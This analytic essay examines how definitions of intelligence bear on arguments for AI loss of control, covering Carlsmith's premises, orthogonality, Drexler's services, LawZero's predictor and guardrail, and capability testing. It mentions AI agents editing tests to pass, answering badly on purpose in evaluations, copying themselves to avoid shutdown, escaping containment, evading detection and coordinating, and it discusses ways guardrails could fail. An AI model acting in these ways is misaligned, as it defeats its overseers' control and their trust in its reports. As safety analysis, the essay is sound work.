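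A simpler argument sometimes given is that these systems have no goals because they do nothing until prompted. Boudry writes in *What Does AI Want?* that if nobody asks them anything, they will sit there "until the end of time". But inactivity doesn't rule out goals, since a person under anaesthetic does nothing either and still has ambitions. The model does need something outside it to start it, but a program can do that as often as its owner likes. The relevant question is whether the model pursues anything consistently each time it runs.

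Success at the assigned task doesn't show whether an agent has a further goal. As with o3, the evidence would have to come from cases where pleasing the grader conflicts with helping the user, such as when the agent could pass a test by editing it. Even then, we would need to see the same preference in unfamiliar situations to distinguish a goal from a habit that training had rewarded.

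## What the argument for loss of control requires of the definition

The argument that people could lose control of advanced AI systems depends on those systems having goals that carry over from training to new situations. In its shortest form, the argument is that a superintelligence would pursue some goal, and power would help with almost any goal, so the system would try to take power from people. The definition of intelligence determines how much of this follows from the word "superintelligence" and how much needs separate support.

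### Carlsmith's six premises

A longer version, with premises that are easier to check one at a time, comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems with three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. Strategic awareness means that those models represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people. The argument is that, by 2070:

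1. It will become possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still seem worth deploying.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage.
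5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones being true. Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5 per cent in 2021, and raised it to more than 10 per cent a year later.

| Premise | Needs intelligence | Needs agency | Needs particular goals |
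|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. Incentives | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. Hard to align | Yes, enough to see how power would help | Yes | Yes, goals that power would serve |
| 4. Seeking power | Yes, enough to do great damage | Yes | Yes, goals that power would serve |
| 5. Disempowerment | Yes, enough to overcome human resistance | Yes | Yes, goals that outweigh any concern for human control |
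| 6. Catastrophe | No | No | No, only a judgement about what makes the future valuable |

Carlsmith introduces agency separately from intelligence, as agentic planning. By "more intelligent" he means better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and he says that he does not mean optimisation power or achieving objectives. Readers who dislike the word can replace it with that list of abilities. The evidence on whether capability brings agency matters for premise 2. Carlsmith writes that he would be substantially comforted if planning and strategic awareness turned out not to be especially useful for the tasks we want AI to do.

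His standard for agentic planning excludes thermostats but includes AlphaGo, which plans its moves using a model of the game. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness, though, because its model covers only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't meet the planning standard unless it writes the plan to advance objectives of its own. A group of systems can meet it even if none of its members does. For example, four programs could together pursue higher earnings for a company if one proposed plans, a second predicted their effect on earnings, a third predicted whether a panel of judges would find them ethical, and a fourth divided the chosen plan into tasks.

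### Putting each definition into the argument

Suppose we replace the three properties in premise 1 with the word "superintelligent" and define it as having a very high score on one of the measures discussed earlier.

| Measure | What a high score guarantees | What still needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward across environments | Behaviour that responds to the evaluator's rewards | Whether the system has lasting goals of its own |
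| Optimisation power | Outcomes that rank highly by the system's own preferences | What it prefers, and whether it would take power from people |
| Empowerment | The ability to influence what it later observes | Whether it uses that influence, and for what |
| Success at convergent goals | A tendency to gain resources and other useful means | Whether it would take them from people |
| Prediction | Accurate forecasts | Whether anyone will turn the predictor into an agent |
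| Expressibility | A wide range of possible behaviour | Which behaviour the system will actually produce |

Universal intelligence supports the argument for loss of control less than its definition in terms of goals suggests, since even a giant table of responses could get a near-perfect score. A high score also doesn't imply strategic awareness, because an environment that contained governments and power stations would probably take a long program to describe and so would add almost nothing to the score.

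If we define intelligence as optimisation power instead, a superintelligence steers outcomes towards its preferences by definition. Jessica Taylor's definition, success at convergent goals, goes further by including much of premise 4, although it makes intelligence depend partly on goals. Defining intelligence as empowerment guarantees only that a system could have a large influence, unless the system also tries to maximise its empowerment.

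The short version of the argument fails if intelligence is defined as prediction, because a superb forecaster could have the models that strategic awareness requires and never use them to plan. It also fails if intelligence is defined as expressibility. A system that could imitate anyone could imitate a dictator or a monk, so it could seek power, but its range alone gives us no reason to expect that it would.

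The choice of definition cannot make dangerous systems more likely. Suppose we are certain that a system will soon forecast better than any human. If superintelligence means predictive ability, then it is coming, but we don't know whether it will pursue goals. If it means optimisation power, it will pursue goals by definition, and the doubt is about whether such a system is coming at all. It would be a mistake to use progress in forecasting as evidence that superintelligence is near, and then switch definitions to conclude that it will pursue goals.

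### How much power a goal would justify

Even if a system does steer towards its own preferences, premises 3 to 5 need more than the observation that power is useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often combine:

- Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would probably pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

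The argument needs the last claim, but the usual defences mostly support the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Nor is misalignment enough to make an AI dangerous, since it might only slightly overvalue people drinking green tea. A dangerous AI would have to care far too little about people losing power, or value something else so much that it outweighed that loss. Thorstad doesn't think mathematical work on power-seeking establishes the last claim either. The results he examines concern keeping options open, which an agent can do by staying switched on, without taking control of anything else.

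This seems right about what the argument has to show, but Thorstad's evidence that the danger is unlikely is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model can know what people want without wanting it, as the experiments with o3 suggest. Thorstad also doubts that a model trained on vast amounts of text would repeat the mistake of a simple game-playing agent that hoarded keys and ignored the chests they opened. GPT-OSS-20B made a milder version of that mistake when it took detours towards a useless key. This is a very long way from disempowering humanity, but broad training evidently doesn't remove such habits completely.

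The orthogonality thesis doesn't fill the gap, because it is only a claim about what is possible. Parents could give a child almost any name, but it doesn't follow that most children have strange names. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people defend this modest claim and then rely on a stronger one about how likely hostile AI is. The modest claim is still a reason to check a system's goals. As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) puts it, training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or have an aversion to power.

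### Whether the argument uses two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Here, they say, intelligence means general intelligence, as in Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Here, they say, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. If the premises use different senses of the word, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

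Müller and Cannon's case rests on what they call frames. An ordinary chess program operates only within the game, so it can't threaten anyone, however well it plays. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the game and realise that it can't win if someone turns it off. But people who can step outside a game can also question its purpose, as an adult does when letting a child win. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. Under the standard argument, it could think of winning by bribing its opponent or killing everyone, but apparently couldn't think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this distinction arbitrary.

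The most direct reply is that the system can have all these thoughts without changing its goal. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a forum discussion that Cannon started, one commenter pointed out that the orthogonality thesis does not restrict which propositions an agent can consider. The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why reflection might leave the goal unchanged. Suppose a paperclip maximiser asks whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would lead to. Switching would usually lead to fewer, so it keeps its goal.

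A paperclip maximiser would change its goal if that led to more paperclips. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and promises 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser reflects on its final goal and rewrites it, using only instrumental reasoning. Häggström concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

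He argues that moral reflection would stop the maximiser only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Even if all three were true, they might not protect us, because the true morality might favour replacing humans with something that experiences more pleasure.

Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, since it assumes that a system can have a stable final goal by which to judge all others. People often don't seem to have one. If an AI were a collection of competing habits, reflection could change its aims considerably, though the changes needn't make it kinder. One commenter in the forum discussion imagines an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become more intelligent. Each might drop some inconsistent beliefs and still prefer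 their own country, because that preference came from history rather than logic.

Another commenter offered AIXI-tl, a computable version of AIXI, as an example of a superintelligence with a fixed goal. A reply objected that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all, so it doesn't show that a system can reason about its goals and still keep them. That objection answers the example but doesn't help Müller and Cannon much, because if a system could be superintelligent without reasoning about its goals, the ability to question them would not be part of superintelligence.

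In the discussion, a commenter observed that most people who worry about AI believe only that it could escape human control, not that it definitely would. Müller and Cannon had meant "definitely", but conceded that the argument might not need it. Their criticism is good against anyone who assumes that a system understands everything except ethics. It is weaker against Carlsmith, who lists the abilities his argument needs, because none of them requires a system to be unable to think about right and wrong.

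### Three criticisms of the goal-based definition

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (Quanta Magazine, 2022) that the usual picture of the danger combines three beliefs: that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, that people could insert any goal into a superintelligent agent, and that the agent would do anything to achieve it. She doubts that intelligence could work this way. In people, at least, it is closely tied to values, a sense of self and a social environment. She expects a generally intelligent AI would also have to develop its goals through its own upbringing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues similarly from biology that evolution never produced intelligence without values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

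This is good evidence about organisms, but developers don't select AI systems for survival. If the conclusion is right and people can't insert goals, they can't simply choose good ones either, which supports premise 3. The criticism lowers the risk only if an AI's upbringing tends to give it values close to ours. Training on human writing might do that, but training that mostly rewards pleasing an unreliable grader might not.

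Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, object that the goal-based definition contains a value judgement. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, like health, which both describes and evaluates. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as a means to whatever ends an agent has, and so leave out the ability to judge which ends are worth pursuing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think this choice encourages developers to build systems that serve their designers' goals and can't question them. They ask us to consider machines that could dissent and help people decide what to aim for.

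They are right that the choice of definition isn't neutral. But if we required good judgement about ends, we would stop calling a paperclip maximiser intelligent, and it would be just as good at strategy and persuasion. Carlsmith's premises would not change, because they refer to those abilities directly. The proposed machines would not necessarily be safer either, since a system that could reject its goals might also resist being switched off.

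Katja Grace's objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) is more damaging, because it applies however we define intelligence. Grace points out that "goal-directed" can mean different things at different steps of the argument. A perfect utility maximiser, which always takes the action with the highest expected utility, would often have reason to control everything that might affect its goal. But perfect maximising takes more computation than any physical system can do, so real agents are at best approximations. Grace puts them on a rough spectrum that starts with a thermostat, moves on to one that also opens the windows, and much further along reaches one that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

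Many useful systems might stay near the thermostat's end of the spectrum. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following an enormous list of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It would reliably tidy the house, but it wouldn't look for new ways to do so or try to improve itself. A more sophisticated AI might make strategic plans for Walmart without considering whether to manipulate everyone's brains, because it behaves like a person trying to make Walmart profitable, and such people don't do that. Grace adds that companies have a reason to avoid extreme maximisers if these are hard to use without causing damage. Employers already tend to prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

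Carlsmith's version partly avoids this objection because it doesn't assume that the systems maximise expected utility or have long-term goals. But it still requires them to recognise and take new opportunities for power, which Grace's Walmart planner might not do. How far along the spectrum a system has to be before it becomes dangerous and how far commercial pressure will push developers are both empirical questions.

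### The argument without the word "intelligence"

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an article in the magazine Reason, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into their definition. They describe intelligence as predicting and steering the world, so, the article argues, every sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world by definition. But an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict your journey time but can't clear the traffic.

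The best answer for defenders is to give up the word. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but each turns some other form of energy into motion. We can call them all engines because of the work they do. Defenders can likewise talk about systems that steer outcomes, whatever is inside them:

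1. People will build systems that steer outcomes, in many areas of life, more effectively than human institutions can.
2. Some of these systems will steer towards outcomes that people don't want.
3. Taking control from people would help them do so, and they will find and use ways to take it.
4. People will fail to stop them.

This version of the argument does not depend on whether a forecaster or a calculator counts as intelligent. Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation no longer applies, because the argument drops the word that might have had two meanings. Reason's objection fails too, since the first premise is now a prediction about what people will build and could turn out to be false. But defenders now need different evidence. A model's record at forecasting or mathematics no longer counts towards the first premise unless they also show that such models steer, or that people will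 use them to build something that does.

One way to provide that evidence is to start from the tasks people want done. *Misalignment and Catastrophe*, a MIRI paper, argues that certain tasks require enough goal-directedness and general capability to cause a catastrophe if the AI were misaligned. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a sceptical discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes this argument and accepts it as coherent, but disagrees strongly, on the basis of intuition, about which tasks need such an AI. It also expresses doubt that either side can do much better than trade comparisons.

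The argument also requires a fairly demanding sense of "steering". Flint's growing tree and Grace's tidying robot both steer towards an outcome, but neither satisfies the third premise, because neither would look for a way around a person who tried to stop it. That premise requires a system that can find new routes to an outcome and will take them when people object, which reintroduces most of what Carlsmith means by agentic planning.

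Carlsmith also considers removing agency and objectives from the argument, and talking only about AI systems that cause catastrophes. But we would then have much less reason to expect the catastrophe. He contrasts a power-seeking AI with contamination from a nuclear accident. Removing radioactive material and keeping it in one place can be very difficult, but the material has no aim of reaching new areas and doesn't work against the clean-up crews.

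## Assessing capability and risk without assuming agency

It is usually easier to find out what an AI system can do than what it would try to do, so some researchers have tried to leave goals out of the discussion. A few propose ways to build very capable AI that has no goals of its own. Others measure only what existing AI systems make possible.

### Intelligence as a set of services

Drexler set out the broadest proposal of this kind, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in a 2019 technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He starts from the tasks AI systems perform for people, and treats general intelligence as the ability to provide a new service whenever someone needs one. Suppose a hospital wants software that can spot a rare disease in scans. One service could gather examples, another could train a model on them, and a third could test the result. An arrangement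 that could do this for any task would be generally intelligent, although none of its parts would have a goal beyond its own job. The hospital could also order an agent, such as a robot to run its stores, as one product among others.

Drexler thinks a collection of research tools could speed up AI research as much as the self-rewriting AI in many stories about runaway progress, without any tool modifying itself. He also argues that a system can give excellent advice without trying to get people to take it. Developers who reward an adviser whenever a client accepts its plan encourage it to flatter and mislead. They can instead score it on how well the plan would work if the client adopted it, so that it gains nothing by persuading the client. He concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages appeal to people for bad reasons.

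In essays from 2025 and 2026, Drexler restates the idea by describing intelligence as a resource rather than an entity. On this view, the important question is what people should do with AI rather than what it will do with them. This usefully corrects the assumption that a superintelligence must be a single mind. But like Barak's forklift comparison, it doesn't show that people will keep intelligence and goals separate.

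Developments since 2019 have only partly matched Drexler's original picture. He expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model can now translate, summarise and write code. He has acknowledged that such models may make general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that people will probably build them.

A collection of services might also behave like an agent when none of its parts does, as with Carlsmith's four programs that together pursue a company's earnings. Drexler replies that a group of systems with different aims need not act as if it were maximising any one thing. But he expects what he calls tropisms. Services that attract money and computing power will tend to spread, so the whole system may drift towards acquiring resources although nobody designed it to. His report leaves the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour to further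 study, and anyone who relied on CAIS for safety would need to know them.

### An AI that explains but does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" designed to keep goals out of the AI model itself. It would explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, has none, however intelligent they are. The Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, with few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

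LawZero, a non-profit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is developing the system. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues use a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, to explain LawZero's notion of a goal. Suppose a message has a 60 per cent chance of being spam. A classifier that minimises the usual log loss does best by reporting 60 per cent. If its developers count errors on spam messages twice, it does best by reporting 75 per cent. Fornasiere and colleagues call this tilt a preference, because the classifier favours one answer for reasons that have nothing to do with the evidence. It is a very thin preference, since the developers chose the weights and the classifier does nothing to make any message spam.

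Two features of the training are meant to prevent such biases. First, the developers rewrite the training text to record who claimed what, so "The Earth is flat" becomes a statement that a certain person wrote this on a certain date. If flat-Earth pages flooded the internet, the system would then learn about the people who write them without changing its estimate of the planet's shape. The rewriting should also stop the system from picking up the goals of the people whose writing it studies.

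The other feature is consequence invariance, which means that nothing in training depends on what happens after the system answers. The developers fix the data in advance and never reward a forecast for its effects. When a forecast could influence what it predicts, the system estimates what would happen if someone published each possible figure, and separate code that people can inspect chooses between the figures. In the earlier bank example, where two different forecasts would both be accurate, this code could choose the less harmful one. Fornasiere and colleagues say that how to get reliable answers to these "what if" questions is still an open problem.

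Repeated use alone could make the finished system part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could ask it how to achieve a goal, follow the answer, report the result and ask again. For example, a fraudster could have it estimate which of fifty emails would be most likely to make a pensioner send money, and a short program could send that email, add the reply to the record and repeat the question. The predictor provides the intelligence, the email account the affordances and the fraudster the goal. Together they have everything that agency requires under this definition, although nobody has changed the predictor.

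LawZero proposes restricting access. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version might be safe if users could ask only factual questions, not questions about how agents would behave. But people are agents, so a strict version of this rule would also exclude forecasts of elections, markets and court rulings.

### The 2026 safety argument

In July 2026, LawZero published a mathematical case that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden aims. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, assume that a guardrail checks every answer before release. The guardrail asks the predictor how likely some specified harm, H, would be if the answer went out and if it did not. It then calculates

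increase in risk = logit P(H if released) − logit P(H if withheld), where logit p = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)),

and blocks the answer if the increase reaches a set limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5. An answer that raised the chance of harm from 1 to 2 per cent would score 0.70, so the guardrail would block it. An answer that raised the chance from 50 to 60 per cent would score only 0.41 and would get through. The scale is therefore strict about harms that are normally rare, which suits catastrophes, but it seems a poor choice for harms that are already likely.

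A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this guardrail, using it would raise the risk of H by more than a set amount compared with never answering anything. The main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

When randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training error, R is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous result would be at most one in a million.

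The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues reason that R is small because serious harm would require many mistakes that all serve the same plan. For example, if a plan needed the guardrail to misjudge 20 particular questions, an unreliable predictor that misjudged each one independently half the time would have about a one in a million chance of making all 20 mistakes. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards harm.

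The argument is weakest in assuming that the mistakes are independent. If a predictor contained its own internal search for some outcome, that one cause could produce all 20 mistakes. Bengio and colleagues accept that such an inner optimiser remains a concern, but argue that it would either show up in the explanations the system has to give or cause enough errors to raise the training loss. That is plausible for a plan that needs hundreds of large errors, but less so for one that needs a few small ones.

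LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that its case does not cover deliberate misuse, honest one-off mistakes, or larger agentic systems that use the predictor as a component. The analysis also assumes that silence is the safe option, which would be false for a system that warns doctors about overdoses.

LawZero's main intended use still involves agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates what the patch would do, and the surrounding software allows the installation only if the estimated risks fall below set limits. Other, partly independent checks would back up the predictor. This arrangement keeps agency in a separate part of the system, where people can see it and stop it.

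### A plan that turns into an agent

In the email example, the fraudster deliberately built an agent around a predictor. Veedrac, a pseudonymous writer, argued in the 2022 essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* that someone trying to be careful could build one by accident.

The model in Veedrac's story only predicts text, but its intuition is better than any human's. It has no desires, keeps no memory between answers and can't think for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds. Its owner, who has read the arguments about AI risk, asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, it replies with a few lines of code. The code prompts a language model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for a program to carry out each idea, and then runs all the programs.

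The model can give this answer without a hidden motive, as long as it can infer that language models can turn ideas into working programs and that trying many ideas will probably bring in more paperclips than trying one. But the code in the answer does have a goal and a simple routine for pursuing it, so the answer is a crude agent even though the model that wrote it is not.

The owner refuses to run the code, which might have crashed or placed unwanted orders. Veedrac also imagines a much worse result, in which one copy of the model identifies poor coordination among the programs and generates code to fix it. Later copies spread to other computers, keep shared records and shut down the less efficient programs. The model itself becomes no more intelligent, because all the improvement is in the programs around it.

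Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't help much, because its answer can include using a different model. If the owner asks only for advice on running a factory, the best advice might be to build self-replicating machines, which somebody could later turn into a weapon. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from "optimality", the ability to find extremely good answers, and that agents are just the most accessible way to carry them out.

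This could happen without any bad intent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are a million workable plans for getting paperclips, and 1,000 of them are dangerous. A weak system that picks a plan roughly at random will pick a dangerous one about once in a thousand attempts. But the most effective plans may be the ones that use the most money, computing power and machinery. If 50 of the best 100 plans are dangerous, a system good enough to choose from those 100 will pick a dangerous one about half the time. It does so because it is very good at meeting the only requirement its owner stated, not because it prefers danger.

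This seems right, but the argument assumes that dangerous plans are more common among the best 100 than elsewhere. If they weren't, greater capability would not make the system's suggestions any more dangerous. A system that understood what its owner meant would also reject most of the dangerous plans, since the owner presumably doesn't want to break the law for stationery. Veedrac's claim that all models will eventually kill us through agents is much stronger than the story supports.

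The owner's refusal to run the code also matters, and Veedrac concedes that a person would find it harder to refuse if an intelligent agent were trying to get them to run it. A model without goals will not argue, wait for a less careful user or hide the code in something else. But this protection depends on someone reading the code first, and many people now let software agents write and run code without checking every line.

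### Testing what a model makes possible

AI companies already assess some risks without asking what their models want. They set capability thresholds in advance, each describing an ability that would call for stronger safeguards. They then test each new model for that ability and add the safeguards if the model has it or they can't rule it out.

Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower one concerns help with weapons that already exist in some form, and the higher concerns novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Both judgements are about what a person could do with the model's help, so they would be the same whether the model was an agent or only a very good reference tool.

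The relevant measure is uplift, the difference between how often people succeed with the model and how often they succeed without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

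This is better evidence than a written exam, because a novice has to understand the advice and carry it out by hand. It doesn't conflict with Anthropic's judgement about Opus 5.5, which is a much later model. It is also weaker evidence of safety than it may sound, because a trial this small could miss a large effect. If AI help doubled the success rate on a difficult procedure from 5 to 10 per cent, we would expect around four successes in one group of about 76 people and eight in the other, and chance alone could easily produce that gap. We also learn little from the trial about uplift for trained biologists, who may need help with different steps.

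The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic about Mythos 5.2, but doubted that tests like these would predict a sudden jump in ability. A model that answered badly on purpose would seem safe, so capability thresholds rely on the assumption that the model will do its best when tested.

### Separating capability from access

A model's abilities matter less if it cannot use them on anything important. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, expresses this as a formula for an agent's impact:

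impact = IKC + KC + C.

I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions the agent is able and permitted to take. Each runs from 0 to 1. K and C are included because someone can do a lot without being clever if they have good instructions, or without understanding much if they have enough authority.

| Invented case | I | K | C | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant system that cannot act or communicate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
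| Brilliant system with a tenth of the possible control | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Simple program with full instructions and full control | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Brilliant system with full control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Luuk concludes that governments and companies should restrict control and knowledge rather than intelligence. This is sensible advice, but the formula can't be evidence for it, because every term contains C (control), so impact is zero by definition when all control is removed. Luuk presents the formula as a hypothesis and supports it with historical examples. Archimedes could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked two thousand years of later mathematics and observation. Many rulers of ordinary ability have done enormous harm because they controlled a state.

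Luuk also simulates systems that search for discoveries by testing one idea at a time. With probability β, the system picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas would work, a system with a higher β finds its next success faster by a factor of

M = (β₁ + (1 − β₁)r) ÷ (β₂ + (1 − β₂)r),

where β₁ belongs to the more intelligent system and β₂ to the other. Take values of 0.9 and 0.1. If one idea in ten works, the more intelligent system is 4.8 times as fast. If one in a hundred works, it is 8.3 times as fast, and it can never be more than nine times as fast.

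Slow experiments limit both systems. Even a system that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one unit. In the simulated digital setting, adding steps that required authorisation cut the more intelligent system's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because that system had been wasting so little time before.

The ceiling on M may be lower in the simulation than in reality, because the simulated systems can only choose which idea to test next. A good scientist can also design one experiment that rules out half the ideas, or find a cheaper way to run it. Luuk accepts that delays offer much less protection when experiments run entirely on computers. The analysis also leaves out alignment. It covers how quickly a system could do great damage if it, or someone using it, tried to, but not how likely that is.

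In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that a catastrophe caused by an AI system acting by itself would depend on the system's capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence, together with weak safeguards. Not every kind of disaster requires all of these, because people can do severe harm with systems that have very little autonomy. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against treating evidence for one step towards catastrophe as evidence for the rest. For example, an excellent score on a reasoning test doesn't show that a system could get into a power station, or that engineers couldn't restore the supply afterwards.

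Some researchers suggest comparing the growth of AI capabilities with the growth of society's ability to control them, but admit that neither has an agreed unit. We can still ask whether a particular safeguard would stop a particular action, which is probably more useful than a single figure for the gap between capability and control.

### Hardness in place of intelligence

Some critics would drop the word "intelligence" altogether. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, published in 2025 by the venture capital firm Pebblebed, Adams argues that fears about superintelligence rest on a word with no technical meaning. Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research group, prefers to talk about computational hardness. A problem is hard in this sense if we have strong theoretical reasons to doubt that any program, however clever, could solve it efficiently.

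Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is a standard example of a hard problem. With 20 cities there are about 60 million billion possible trips, and nobody knows a method that quickly finds the shortest one for every long list. Adams suggests building barriers around AI that it could get past only by solving problems like this, just as cryptographers design codes that an attacker could break only by solving a hard problem.

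Adams goes too far in saying that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure is an exact definition that supports many theorems, though people disagree about whether it captures what they mean by the word. But hardness has the advantage of not requiring assumptions about agency, because a system can't solve a problem that is too hard for it, whether or not it wants the answer or is an agent at all.

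Few dangerous tasks require a perfect solution to a hard problem. A delivery company can save a lot of money with a route that is 1 per cent longer than the shortest one, and a burglar needs only one unlocked window. Hardness results usually concern the most difficult cases of a problem, so typical cases may still be easy. These results also depend on P ≠ NP, a conjecture that nobody has proved.

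Cryptography is also less secure than Pebblebed's article suggests. Many codes rely on problems such as factoring large numbers, which may turn out to be easier than the route problem, so a code could fail even if the conjecture is true. Adams wrote that serious people were mostly not worried about AI defeating cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards were not affected. But using hard problems as a barrier depends on knowing which problems are hard, and AI is now changing what we know about that.

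### Which risks need an agent

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the dangers of AI by cause. Misuse happens when people deliberately use AI to do harm. Misalignment happens when an AI system pursues something its developers didn't intend. Systemic risks come from the way AI changes economies and institutions, even if every system works as designed. The paper treats accidents as making all the other risks worse. Listing accidents separately and dividing loss of control in two helps show where agency matters.

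| Risk | Example | Does the AI need a goal of its own? | What gives the harm its direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A criminal uses a model to plan a cyberattack | No | The criminal |
| Accident | A model recommends the wrong dose and nobody notices | No | Nothing |
| Structural harm | Firms automate so quickly that workers lose their bargaining power | No | Competition |
| Gradual loss of control | Officials rely on AI until they can no longer govern without it | No | Convenience and competition |
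| Active loss of control | A system copies itself to another computer to avoid being shut down | Yes | The system |

Most of the table makes sense without any claim about what AI wants. That includes gradual loss of control, which could be as permanent as the active kind. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people might hand over more and more authority until they could not realistically take it back. Specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of an instruction but not its purpose, is a borderline case. It requires some kind of search for ways to score well, as in Veedrac's story, but not a goal that lasts beyond the task.

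Even when a system can cause harm without agency, its capability alone is a poor guide to how much harm it will cause. Suppose a medical model makes one serious mistake in every 10,000 recommendations, and doctors use it a million times a year, resulting in 100 serious mistakes. If a better model makes one in every 100,000, doctors may trust it enough to use it 50 million times a year, resulting in 500. To predict accidents, we also need to know how people will use the system, just as predicting misuse requires some idea of how many people want to do harm.

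Active loss of control depends on what the system would try to do, which a capability score doesn't measure. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and worked together towards goals that nobody had given them. Tests of hacking ability could have shown in advance that the agents were able to do this, but not that they would do it during an ordinary task, or how often.

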